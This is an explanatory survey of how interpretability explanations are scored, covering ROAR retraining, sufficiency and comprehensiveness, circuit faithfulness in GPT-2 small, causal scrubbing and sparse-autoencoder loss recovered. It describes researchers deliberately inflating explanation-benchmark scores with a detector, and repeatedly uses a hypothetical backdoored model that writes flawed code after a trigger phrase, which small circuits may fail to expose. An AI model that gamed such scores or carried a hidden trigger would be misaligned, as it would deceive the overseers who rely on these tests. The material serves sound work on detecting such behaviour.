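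Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each combination of method and share of pixels removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used eight methods, five shares and three repeats, which makes 120 training runs. It did not include this test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the training would have required too much computation.

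Retraining also makes redundancy a bigger problem. If the tester deletes "dull" from every review, a new network can learn to rely on "overlong", even if the original network ignored it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant input is removed. ROAR evaluates an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it cannot check an individual explanation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test also has a persistent bias towards blurry explanations.

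ROAR's first results were surprising because many popular explanation methods did no better than random rankings. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues reproduced this on three image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) and traced much of it to negative importance scores. For instance, a striped coat might get a negative score for "cat" because it is stronger evidence for "tiger". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the stripes stay in the pictures of cats. The new network learns to use them to identify the animal and remains accurate, which makes the explanation method look bad.

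Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, so that a good explanation leads to higher accuracy after retraining. Instead of retraining the whole network, they briefly adjust the original network's final layer, using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes through the data. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network unchanged. It still requires access to the weights and explanations for many training examples.

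With these changes, the ranking of three explanation methods matched theory on all three small datasets, and a method called integrated gradients came first. This agreement is the main evidence for the new tests. On a larger image network called SwinT, however, integrated gradients did little better than random. Cai and colleagues attributed this to weaknesses in the method, although they blamed the test when results under ROAR conflicted with theory. They give plausible mechanisms in both cases, but agreement with theory cannot validate the new tests if disagreement does not count against them.

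### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on how the network behaves on fragments that never occur in normal use, so someone could change that behaviour and leave everything else as it was. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) does this by adding a detector that distinguishes between full texts, highlighted words and leftovers. Full texts go to the original network. The system gives the original answer a probability of 1 when the detector recognises highlighted words and 0 when it recognises leftovers.

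On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or the highlighted words. The score for randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME, the best of the methods, achieved on the unmodified network. Sufficiency changed much less on these reviews because the unmodified network already had an average confidence of 85.8% when given only the highlighted words, which left little room for improvement.

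Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency as p(r) − p(x), so that higher is better. Adding the two scores gives:

(p(r) − p(x)) + (p(x) − p(x∖r)) = p(r) − p(x∖r)

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the sum cannot exceed 1. It reaches 1 only when the network gives its answer a probability of 1 from the highlighted words and 0 from the rest, which is what the modified system is built to do. The average sum rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on the yes-or-no questions.

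The confidence on the full input, p(x), cancels out of the sum and only determines how much each score can contribute. Sufficiency can be at most 1 − p(x) and comprehensiveness at most p(x), so when a network is 95% confident, the first can add at most 0.05 and the second at most 0.95. Once the network has chosen its answer, the sum depends only on its confidence on the two fragments, not on the full text that the explanation is about.

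A developer is unlikely to add such a detector by accident, but training a network to do well on these scores might produce a similar effect unintentionally, and no one could tell the difference from the scores. Using a separate evaluator trained on masked text does not solve this either. An explanation could highlight a full stop in every text the network classifies as positive and a comma in every text it classifies as negative, and the evaluator could learn the code. Hsia and colleagues found that two simple codes were enough to get optimal scores from this kind of evaluator.

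### Tests that rank the same explanations differently

Even without any manipulation or strange inputs, the tests can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues compare sufficiency and comprehensiveness with a third test, infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each feature a number. The test treats these numbers as predictions of how much the network's score will fall when someone perturbs the features, and averages the squared errors:

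infidelity = mean of (predicted change − actual change)²

Lower is better. In their example, an input has four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table shows three explanations of this input, with sufficiency and comprehensiveness computed from each one's two highest-ranked features:

| Explanation | Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
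|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A scores best on infidelity, B on sufficiency and C on comprehensiveness. A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping just its top two features gives a score of only 1, because the score depends on combinations of features. Dividing every number by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking.

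Shanklin and colleagues divide a test into three parts (comparisons, assessment and aggregation), which show where the disagreement comes from. Sufficiency compares the model's output on the full input with its output on the highlighted features alone, and a drop counts against the explanation. Comprehensiveness deletes the highlighted features instead, so a drop counts in the explanation's favour. At a given explanation length, each measure makes only one comparison, so there is nothing to aggregate. Infidelity makes many comparisons, assesses each by its squared error and takes the mean.

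They rebuilt eight published tests from these parts, and each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original does. This supports their view that the tests define different quantities. If so, more careful measurement will not make the tests agree, and a tester has to choose one based on what the explanation is for.

Comprehensiveness is fairly clearly the better measure for the model that writes flawed code after a trigger phrase, because a tester looking for the cause wants to know what the flaw depends on. Deleting the phrase from one of the 10 affected requests would restore sound code and produce a high score. Sufficiency would be of little use, because the phrase alone does not ask for any code. But comprehensiveness helps only a tester who already has one of those 10 requests, since the other 99,990 do not contain the phrase.

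Shanklin and colleagues' main case is harder. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. Their method switches factors such as credit history from the reference's values to the applicant's, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order of switching. The lender then gives the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

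The notice has to explain why the lender rejected the application and where the applicant fell short, so Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their own example uses a profile well inside the approved range.

The purpose does not settle how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4 when combined, but have no effect separately. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The method assigns 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either omitted factor would remove the full 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

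Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice but fail on another. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method assigns no effect to either factor, just as with "dull" and "overlong". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is, in some cases, a reason not to split joint effects, but that it does not provide an alternative rule.

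## Ablating everything outside a circuit

A tester scores a circuit by keeping its components, ablating everything else, and checking whether the network can still do the task. This applies the sufficiency test from the previous section to the inside of the network instead of the input.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In the task, called indirect object identification, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper proposed a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

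Scoring the circuit takes four steps:

1. Run the intact network on many such prompts and measure its performance. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, which is ln(p/q), where p is the probability of the right name and q that of the other name. It averaged 3.56, a ratio of about 35 to 1.
2. Compute a replacement value for each head. They averaged its output over prompts with the same wording but three unrelated names. The average keeps what these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but loses the information about which name.
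3. Run the original prompts again, replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The heads in the circuit compute as usual from whatever now reaches them.
4. Divide the new logit difference by the original one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the original result as 87%.

Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the network's other main components, its MLP layers, intact, so the 87% is the score of the 26 heads plus all the MLP layers. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

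### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit. Niels and Iván, who analysed them in a post called *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, give the formulas. Let F(M) be the performance of the whole network and F(C) that of the circuit, and let ∖K mean that the tester also ablates the components in K:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
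- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every subset K of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is some subset K of the others for which |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| is large.

The completeness test ablates the same components in the network and the circuit, then checks that performance drops equally in both. GPT-2 small, for example, has back-up heads that copy the name only when the usual name movers are ablated. A circuit that omits these back-ups fails the test, because ablating the name movers lowers its performance much more than the network's.

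Testing completeness on every subset takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each added component. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing each one means running both the network and the circuit on a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that adds one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Their circuit did better than a simpler circuit that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest of these tests.

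Many later papers use a test that takes much less compute. They ablate the whole circuit and see whether performance collapses. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this completeness too, with an ideal score of 0, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls it necessity. The test covers only one of the 67 million subsets, the one in which K is the entire circuit, but it can detect a problem that faithfulness cannot. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that a faithful circuit can support the task without the intact network depending on it, because other components may compensate when the circuit is gone.

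Passing all three of the original tests does not guarantee a sensible circuit either. Niels and Iván imagine a network in which component A does the whole task, while two other components always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. The circuit containing all three components is faithful and complete. It also counts as minimal, because ablating either constant component on its own ruins the output. Yet A alone passes the same tests. The minimality test checks components one at a time, so it does not detect that the two constant components can be removed together.

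### How back-ups get left out

Back-up components are easy to miss when searching for a circuit, as well as when testing one. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with logic gates. A component acts as an AND gate if it needs signals from both of two earlier components, and as an OR gate if either signal is enough.

Researchers can look for the important signals by noising or denoising. In noising, they run the model on a normal prompt but replace one signal with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as one with different names. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt but restore one signal to its value from the normal prompt.

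| Gate | Noising one signal | Denoising one signal |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The output breaks, so both signals look important | Nothing changes, so neither does |
| OR | Nothing changes, so neither signal looks important | The output recovers, so both do |

Most discovery methods use noising. Some estimate the effect of each signal separately and miss both inputs to an OR gate. Others remove signals one after another. They drop the first input because removing it has no effect, then keep the second because it has become essential. Which input they keep depends on the order of the search.

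A faithfulness score doesn't reveal this, because a circuit needs only one of each OR gate's inputs to reproduce the output. A search for the smallest faithful circuit tends to drop the others. Suppose that, in the model that writes flawed code after a trigger phrase, either of two heads can detect the phrase. A circuit with only one of them could score 100%, but the model would still write flawed code if an engineer disabled that head.

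Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising in three discovery methods and tested the results on GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits from the network did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, so the combined search had found more of what the network relied on. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation because it makes the advantage of their circuits hard to demonstrate, but it also shows that measuring faithfulness provides little information about back-ups.

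### Scores below 0 and above 1

Faithfulness can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not a true fraction, although people read a value of 0.87 as "87% of the behaviour". *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports values of 0.20 and 3.48 for two circuits in the same small model, Pythia-70m. The circuits consisted of sparse-autoencoder features that affect how the model reads ambiguous openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, "the bill" is the thing signed, but if "was" comes next, it is the subject of a new clause. The performance measure was the difference between the logits of these two continuations.

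They suggest that the circuit scoring 3.48 left out many features that push against the ones it included. Suppose some features add 10 to a logit difference and others subtract 8, so the network's total is 2. A circuit with features that add 7 and none that subtract would score 7/2, or 3.5. Adding the missing features would bring the score down towards 1. Hanna and Mueller found that their scores did approach 1, slowly and unevenly, as they included more features. Getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in the larger Gemma-2-2b, where their original circuits had scored 0.07 and 0.23.

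*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a faithfulness of −0.85 for an indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 that was both found and tested on prompts with three people. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a 79-head circuit kept about 60% of the intact model's margin for the correct answer. The final 189-head circuit did better than the intact model, which is also a departure from the model's behaviour.

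*Slaying the Hydra* describes two summary scores that combine faithfulness across circuit sizes but treat overshooting differently. The area under the faithfulness curve rewards a circuit for faithfulness above 1, while the area between the curve and 1 penalises it.

Scores for single prompts can be far more extreme. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) describe a prompt whose score was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 with a circuit of 31 connections, but about 80 away with a larger circuit. They trace such values to a denominator close to zero, which occurs when the network's output barely changes between a normal prompt and a corrupted one. The raw gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on these prompts, so they consider the extreme scores largely harmless.

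That is reassuring about the circuits but not about the averages. Hanna and Mueller, for example, average the ratios for each sentence, which gives the most weight to sentences where the network barely prefers either reading. Reporting the raw gap alongside the ratio would show this.

### One circuit, many scores

In 2024, Miller and colleagues rescored the 26-head circuit with small changes to the method. They varied three things:

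- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating a node replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Ablating an edge replaces it for only one of them. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores.
- **Mean or resample ablation.** Resample ablation gave lower scores, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Token positions.** Wang and colleagues specified the positions in the sentence at which each head matters. Ignoring those positions lowered the score.

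Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so the version of the test closest to their claim used edge ablation at those positions. That version's median score was well over 100%.

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a substantially higher score. Scores were also higher when the sentence named the recipient second ("John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John"). The circuit matched the network on average but not on many of the prompts. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

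Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges with edge ablation and, if the circuit specifies positions, testing it at those positions. The replacement value has no single right answer because it partly defines the task. Mean ablation leaves in place the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the name, whereas under zero ablation the circuit has to supply that information too.

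The choice of ablation can change which connections a circuit seems to need. One example is a tiny network compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". The program uses only each character's position from one of the network's connections. Resampling that connection from another input doesn't affect the output, because the positions are the same, so the connection can be left out of the circuit. Zero ablation deletes the positions, so the connection has to be included. Earlier researchers treated the circuit required by zero ablation as the correct answer and marked down discovery methods that used resampling for failing to find it. When the ablations matched, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

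### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Scores on an unstable scale could still be useful if they ranked circuits correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. It compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components or connections, so that neither had an advantage in size.

Each circuit got two scores. Its validation faithfulness was the average KL divergence from the intact network on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Its held-out agreement was the share of 100 other prompts on which it gave the same answer as the intact network, even if that answer was wrong. For the Greater-Than task, the researchers instead counted valid answers, such as any ending above 17 for "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". A pair of circuits was misranked if the one with higher faithfulness had lower agreement. The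 researchers varied the ablation used for faithfulness but always measured agreement under resampling.

The first experiment used no discovery method. It took known circuits for 14 tasks, four in ordinary language models and ten in small networks built to contain a known mechanism, and replaced some of each circuit's components, from a single one up to 75% of them, with components from outside the circuit. When faithfulness was also measured with resampling, it misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4% under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation, which is worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher by faithfulness had a held-out score 25.5 percentage points lower than the other circuit's, on average.

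Zero ablation was not always the worst choice. In comparisons of the published indirect-object circuit with edited versions, faithfulness misranked 33.9% of pairs under mean ablation but 3.9% under zero ablation.

The researchers then ran four automated discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. The results for the four language-model tasks were:

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Average loss |
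|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

In the misranked pairs, the loss is how much lower the preferred circuit's held-out score was than the other circuit's. The losses were small under resampling, so many of these mistakes involved circuits of nearly equal quality. Replacing KL divergence with a difference in logits or probabilities produced similar error rates.

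Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to context distortion, their term for how ablation changes the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the network. A circuit can therefore score well because it is robust to these changes rather than because it does what the network does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose held-out scores differed by at least half a point. Without changing the circuits, they restored some of the signals outside them to their values in the intact network, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component, was enough to correct the ranking.

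This is good evidence that the replaced signals can cause misranking, but weaker evidence of how much, because a pair counted as corrected if any of up to 50 attempts worked. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may give a circuit information it would not have computed on its own.

The larger limitation is that held-out agreement is itself an ablation score. The "better" circuit in each pair is the one that reproduces the network's answers under resampling, so the 53.4% on Greater-Than shows only that zero ablation and resampling give different results. As evidence that resampling is right, Geng and colleagues report that nine of the ten known circuits in the purpose-built networks score over 97.5% on held-out agreement and the tenth scores 97.3%, and that performance generally falls as they swap out more of a known circuit. But the published circuit for completing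 Python documentation matches its network on only 34% of answers. Either that circuit is poor or resampling is a poor way to test it. The 13.2% to 24.4% for discovery methods avoids this problem because both scores used resampling, but a circuit can match the network's answers under resampling and still work differently.

### Different prompts and wrong answers

Using a single score for a task also assumes that the network handles the whole task with one circuit. Wu and colleagues found a counterexample by identifying a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. On a task in which GPT-2 small matches a verb to a singular or plural subject, the circuits fell into two groups according to the wording of the sentence. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups.

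Two circuits can overlap little and still reflect the same mechanism, since a search may pick either half of an OR gate. But arbitrary choices would probably not match the wording so closely. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Some of the variation between circuits comes from the discovery method. Their own method produced circuits that changed as little as EAP-IG's, or less, when they drew a new batch of prompts with the same wording. Such improvements cannot help with untested wordings.

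Circuits also tend to fail to reproduce the network's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the 26-head circuit separately on prompts that GPT-2 small gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the same answer as the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network got right, but on only 15.2% of those the network got wrong. When the network wrongly chose "John", the circuit usually chose "Mary".

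The network was wrong on 225 of 26,000 prompts in one of the test sets. At that rate, the circuit would agree with the network about 98.8% of the time overall, and a rule that always gave the correct name would agree 99.1% of the time.

Three automatically discovered circuits had the same weakness. They reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors, even though their discovery methods aimed to match the network's full output probabilities. One reason is that in many errors the wrong answer scores only slightly higher than the right one, so a small disturbance can reverse the result. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally small margins, the gap in reproduction rates shrank on several other tasks but remained for every indirect-object circuit they tested.

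Adding 63 head-and-position pairs to the 26-head circuit recovered much of the missing information. The share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 points. The original score of 0.956 did not show that these components mattered.

### Likely and unlikely outputs

The logit difference compares only two names. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a probability of 49% on average, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations, most of which do not affect the score.

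In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a network is needed to reproduce its whole next-token distribution. They ran ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on several thousand short Wikipedia passages. For each passage, they built a subgraph by working backwards from the output and adding the connections that carried the largest signals. They set all other connections to zero and compared the subgraph's next-token probabilities with the full model's.

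About 0.1% of the connections were enough to recover the most likely token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered the tokens that make up the top 40% to 60% of the probability. Recovering more than that took about ten times as many connections. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million connections, so 0.1% is roughly 5,000 connections and 1% is roughly 50,000. Subgraphs tended to need more connections when the most likely token was a rare word.

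These sizes are upper limits, because a large signal is not always important and a better search might find smaller subgraphs. Zero ablation may also have made the small subgraphs look worse than they are. But the general pattern held across all ten models, and it matters for any behaviour a model produces only occasionally. If a model has a 1% chance of writing flawed code in response to a request, a small circuit can reproduce the model's most likely answer every time and still leave out whatever produces the flaw.

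## Fraction of loss recovered

Circuit tests usually score one narrow task, such as choosing between two names. The fraction of loss recovered scores a network's overall performance, which for a language model is usually its cross-entropy loss on ordinary text:

fraction of loss recovered = (L_baseline − L_description) / (L_baseline − L_original)

L_original is the loss of the intact network. L_description is the loss after a tester replaces part of the network's internal signal according to the description and lets the rest of the network run. L_baseline is the loss after the tester deliberately damages the same signal, such as by setting it to zero. The fraction of loss recovered is the usual coverage formula, with the increase in loss as D.

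Researchers use this score mainly to test SAEs and in causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about how a network computes its answers. For SAEs, *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs of a language model on the same text: one with the model intact, one with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the activations at a chosen layer, and one with those activations set to zero.

### Causal scrubbing

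The method comes from *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. A hypothesis lists the components that matter, what each one represents about the input, and which of them feed into which. If the hypothesis is right, a tester can replace a component's activation with its activation on any other input that is equivalent under the hypothesis, and the network should perform just as well. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible at once.

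Suppose a network reads three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component D outputs "true" if either check succeeds. D also reads a component C, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number matters. The test of this hypothesis (Redwood's own example, with some invented inputs) has six steps:

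1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), which has the label "true". The tester will use only the label.
2. Draw a second input for which D should give the same answer, say (8, 0, 4).
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, say (6, 1, 9). For B, draw one that agrees on whether the second number is above 3, say (2, 3, 5).
4. Run A with 6 as its first number and the other two numbers from an unrelated input, since A should ignore them. Run B with 3 as its second number in the same way. Run C on an unrelated input.
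5. Feed the three results into D, and compute the loss of its output against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true", because A's check succeeds on 6 as it would on 8. If A instead checks whether the first number is above 7, the check fails on 6, D outputs "false", and the loss rises.

Redwood Research prefers replacing C's activations with those from other inputs (resampling) to setting them to zero, because the hypothesis is that C carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it. D might depend on C's output having its usual size, which resampling preserves.

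The method showed that one well-known explanation was incomplete. In the two-head circuit that continues A B C A B with C, the second head attends to positions where the previous token matches the current one. A simple version of this explanation recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model, on web text where such copying was likely to help. Redwood's researchers raised this to 86% by adding more information paths to the explanation, such as letting the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

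However, a wrong hypothesis can still score well. If it names a feature of the input that nearly always occurs with the correct one, swaps based on the named feature will usually preserve the correct one too. The tester is also limited to swaps that the data allow, and so cannot introduce a trigger phrase that no input contains.

### Worse than a constant guess

Redwood's other test case was a three-layer network that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". According to the hypothesis, two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. More detailed versions also described how these heads get information from earlier layers.

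| What the tester ran | Loss (nats) | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| What the three heads check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Also how the first two get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Instead, how the third gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Network with shuffled labels (the baseline) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

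The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail allows more swaps. The full version uses up to 51 different inputs at a time.

A score of 72% is lower than a constant guess would get. Of the strings, 26% were balanced, so a rule that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of −0.26 ln(0.26) − 0.74 ln(0.74), or 0.573 nats. That is less than half the loss under the full hypothesis. On the same scale, this rule would score (4.30 − 0.573) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 87%.

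The constant guess scores so well because the baseline's loss is so high that almost any cautious guess does much better. The network is nearly certain of its answers, and about 39% of the shuffled labels contradict them, with an average loss of about 11 nats each.

Redwood's researchers accepted that they should have included this comparison, but argued that the result was still meaningful. The swaps make the network wrong more often without making it less confident, so each error adds a lot to the loss. The researchers expected that rescaling the network's confidence would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this. The network is right 82% of the time under the full hypothesis, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. If the network had given each of its answers a probability of 0.82, its loss would have been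 0.47 nats, below the constant guess's 0.573. The hypothesis therefore does contain information about the network's answers, but "72% explained" is a poor summary of how much.

The scores also did not make errors in the hypothesis obvious. An earlier version left out the check on the first parenthesis and still recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers knew that 88% was too low only because they had a better hypothesis, which recovered 93%.

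One of the researchers later regretted having thought they knew what such percentages meant. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores left it unclear whether the explanations were mostly right or too incomplete to be useful. The researcher proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging the results by whether they help with another task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. In a later review, a member of the team still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of its kind, and said the group had stopped working on interpretability partly because of its discouraging results.

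### Zero ablation as a baseline

SAE scores have a similar problem. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2 nats, which rises to 3 when SAE reconstructions replace the activations at one layer and to 13 when zeros replace them. The SAE recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss.

The one extra nat is nevertheless a severe loss of ability, since the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) falls from 13.5% to 5.0%. The score is high because setting a whole layer to zero makes the model worse than one that gives every token the same probability, which would have a loss of only 10.8 nats with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

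Gentler baselines give the same SAE lower scores:

| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros at the layer | 13 | 91% |
| Equal probability for every token | 10.8 | 89% |
| Mean ablation, if its loss were 7 | 7 | 80% |
| A weak but working language model | 4 | 50% |

Zero ablation is practical because it matches the baseline used in earlier papers and does not require researchers to choose which inputs to average over. When they compare SAEs at the same layer of the same model on the same text, the choice of baseline does not affect which SAE scores higher. But the score is misleading if someone reads 91% as the share of the model's behaviour that the SAE captures.

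Raw losses make the damage easier to see. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports them for nine models, including four sizes of Pythia. Inserting a single SAE into Pythia-6.9B raised its loss from 2.967 to 3.205 nats, slightly above the 3.190 of the intact Pythia-1.4B, which is a fifth the size.

With a baseline of 13 nats, that SAE would score 97.6%. On the same scale, the intact Pythia-70M would score 84% as a description of Pythia-6.9B, which is about a hundred times larger.

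A large baseline also makes improvements look small. The same paper tests a variant that removes the direction in which activations vary most before applying the SAE and restores it afterwards. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the loss added by the SAE by 44%, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. With a baseline of 13 nats, the fraction of loss recovered would rise only from 99.1% to 99.5%.

### From loss to compute

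The same difference in raw loss can represent very different amounts of ability. A model can reduce its loss from very high to moderate by learning common words and simple grammar. Reducing it further requires learning harder material, such as facts and long-range connections in the text, which takes much more training.

Suppose that the lowest achievable loss is 1.5 nats and that every hundredfold increase in training compute halves a model's distance from it. Reducing the loss from 4.5 to 4.0 nats then takes about 3.4 times as much compute, while reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0 takes 100 times as much. The SAE in the earlier example scored 91% but raised the model's loss from 2 to 3 nats. On this curve, training a model to a loss of 3 takes only about 1/1,500 of the compute needed to reach 2. These numbers are invented, but real losses also tend to fall more and more slowly as compute grows.

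Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues proposed reporting this kind of compute equivalent in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, at a layer about five-sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced that layer's activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes the same result as "roughly 10x less compute".

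The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. Both figures measure the same damage. If zero ablation had raised GPT-4's loss by 10 nats, for example, the missing 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, and once loss falls only slowly with added compute, a reduction of 0.18 nats can take a great deal of it. Gao and colleagues include the 98.2% only for completeness, because they think even a very poor explanation can score highly against zero ablation.

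The compute equivalent is the easiest of these measures to interpret, but it requires knowing how loss changes with compute for models of the same kind. That curve is hard to fit precisely, and training a series of models to fit it is expensive. Many published model families include smaller models, though, so a tester can often make a rough comparison like the one between the two Pythia models.

Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A large model with an SAE inserted might still know rare facts but lose track of long sentences, while a small intact model with the same loss might follow long sentences but not know rare facts. To find out what the SAE has damaged, a tester has to examine the altered model's answers.

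### Errors that cancel

Every measure so far compares average losses, so a description can change what a network does without changing its score. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives an example with a simple program whose input is a few digits followed by either 1 or −1. The program should output the sum, but it always adds 2 by mistake, so its average error is 2.

Now suppose someone proposes the false hypothesis that the program ignores the final number. Causal scrubbing tests this by replacing the final number with one from a random input:

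| Final number | Replacement | Share of cases | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Either | The same number | 50% | 2 | 2 |

The average error is still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, of the loss. Yet the swaps changed the program's output in half of the cases. Some happened to correct the program's mistake, which exactly offset the swaps that increased the error.

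Cancellation of this kind can occur only if the network makes errors, because no swap can improve on a perfect answer. It can always occur in language models, since nobody can predict every next word with certainty. It also depends on the choice of loss. Under squared error, the average in this example would rise from 4 to 6 and reveal the problem.

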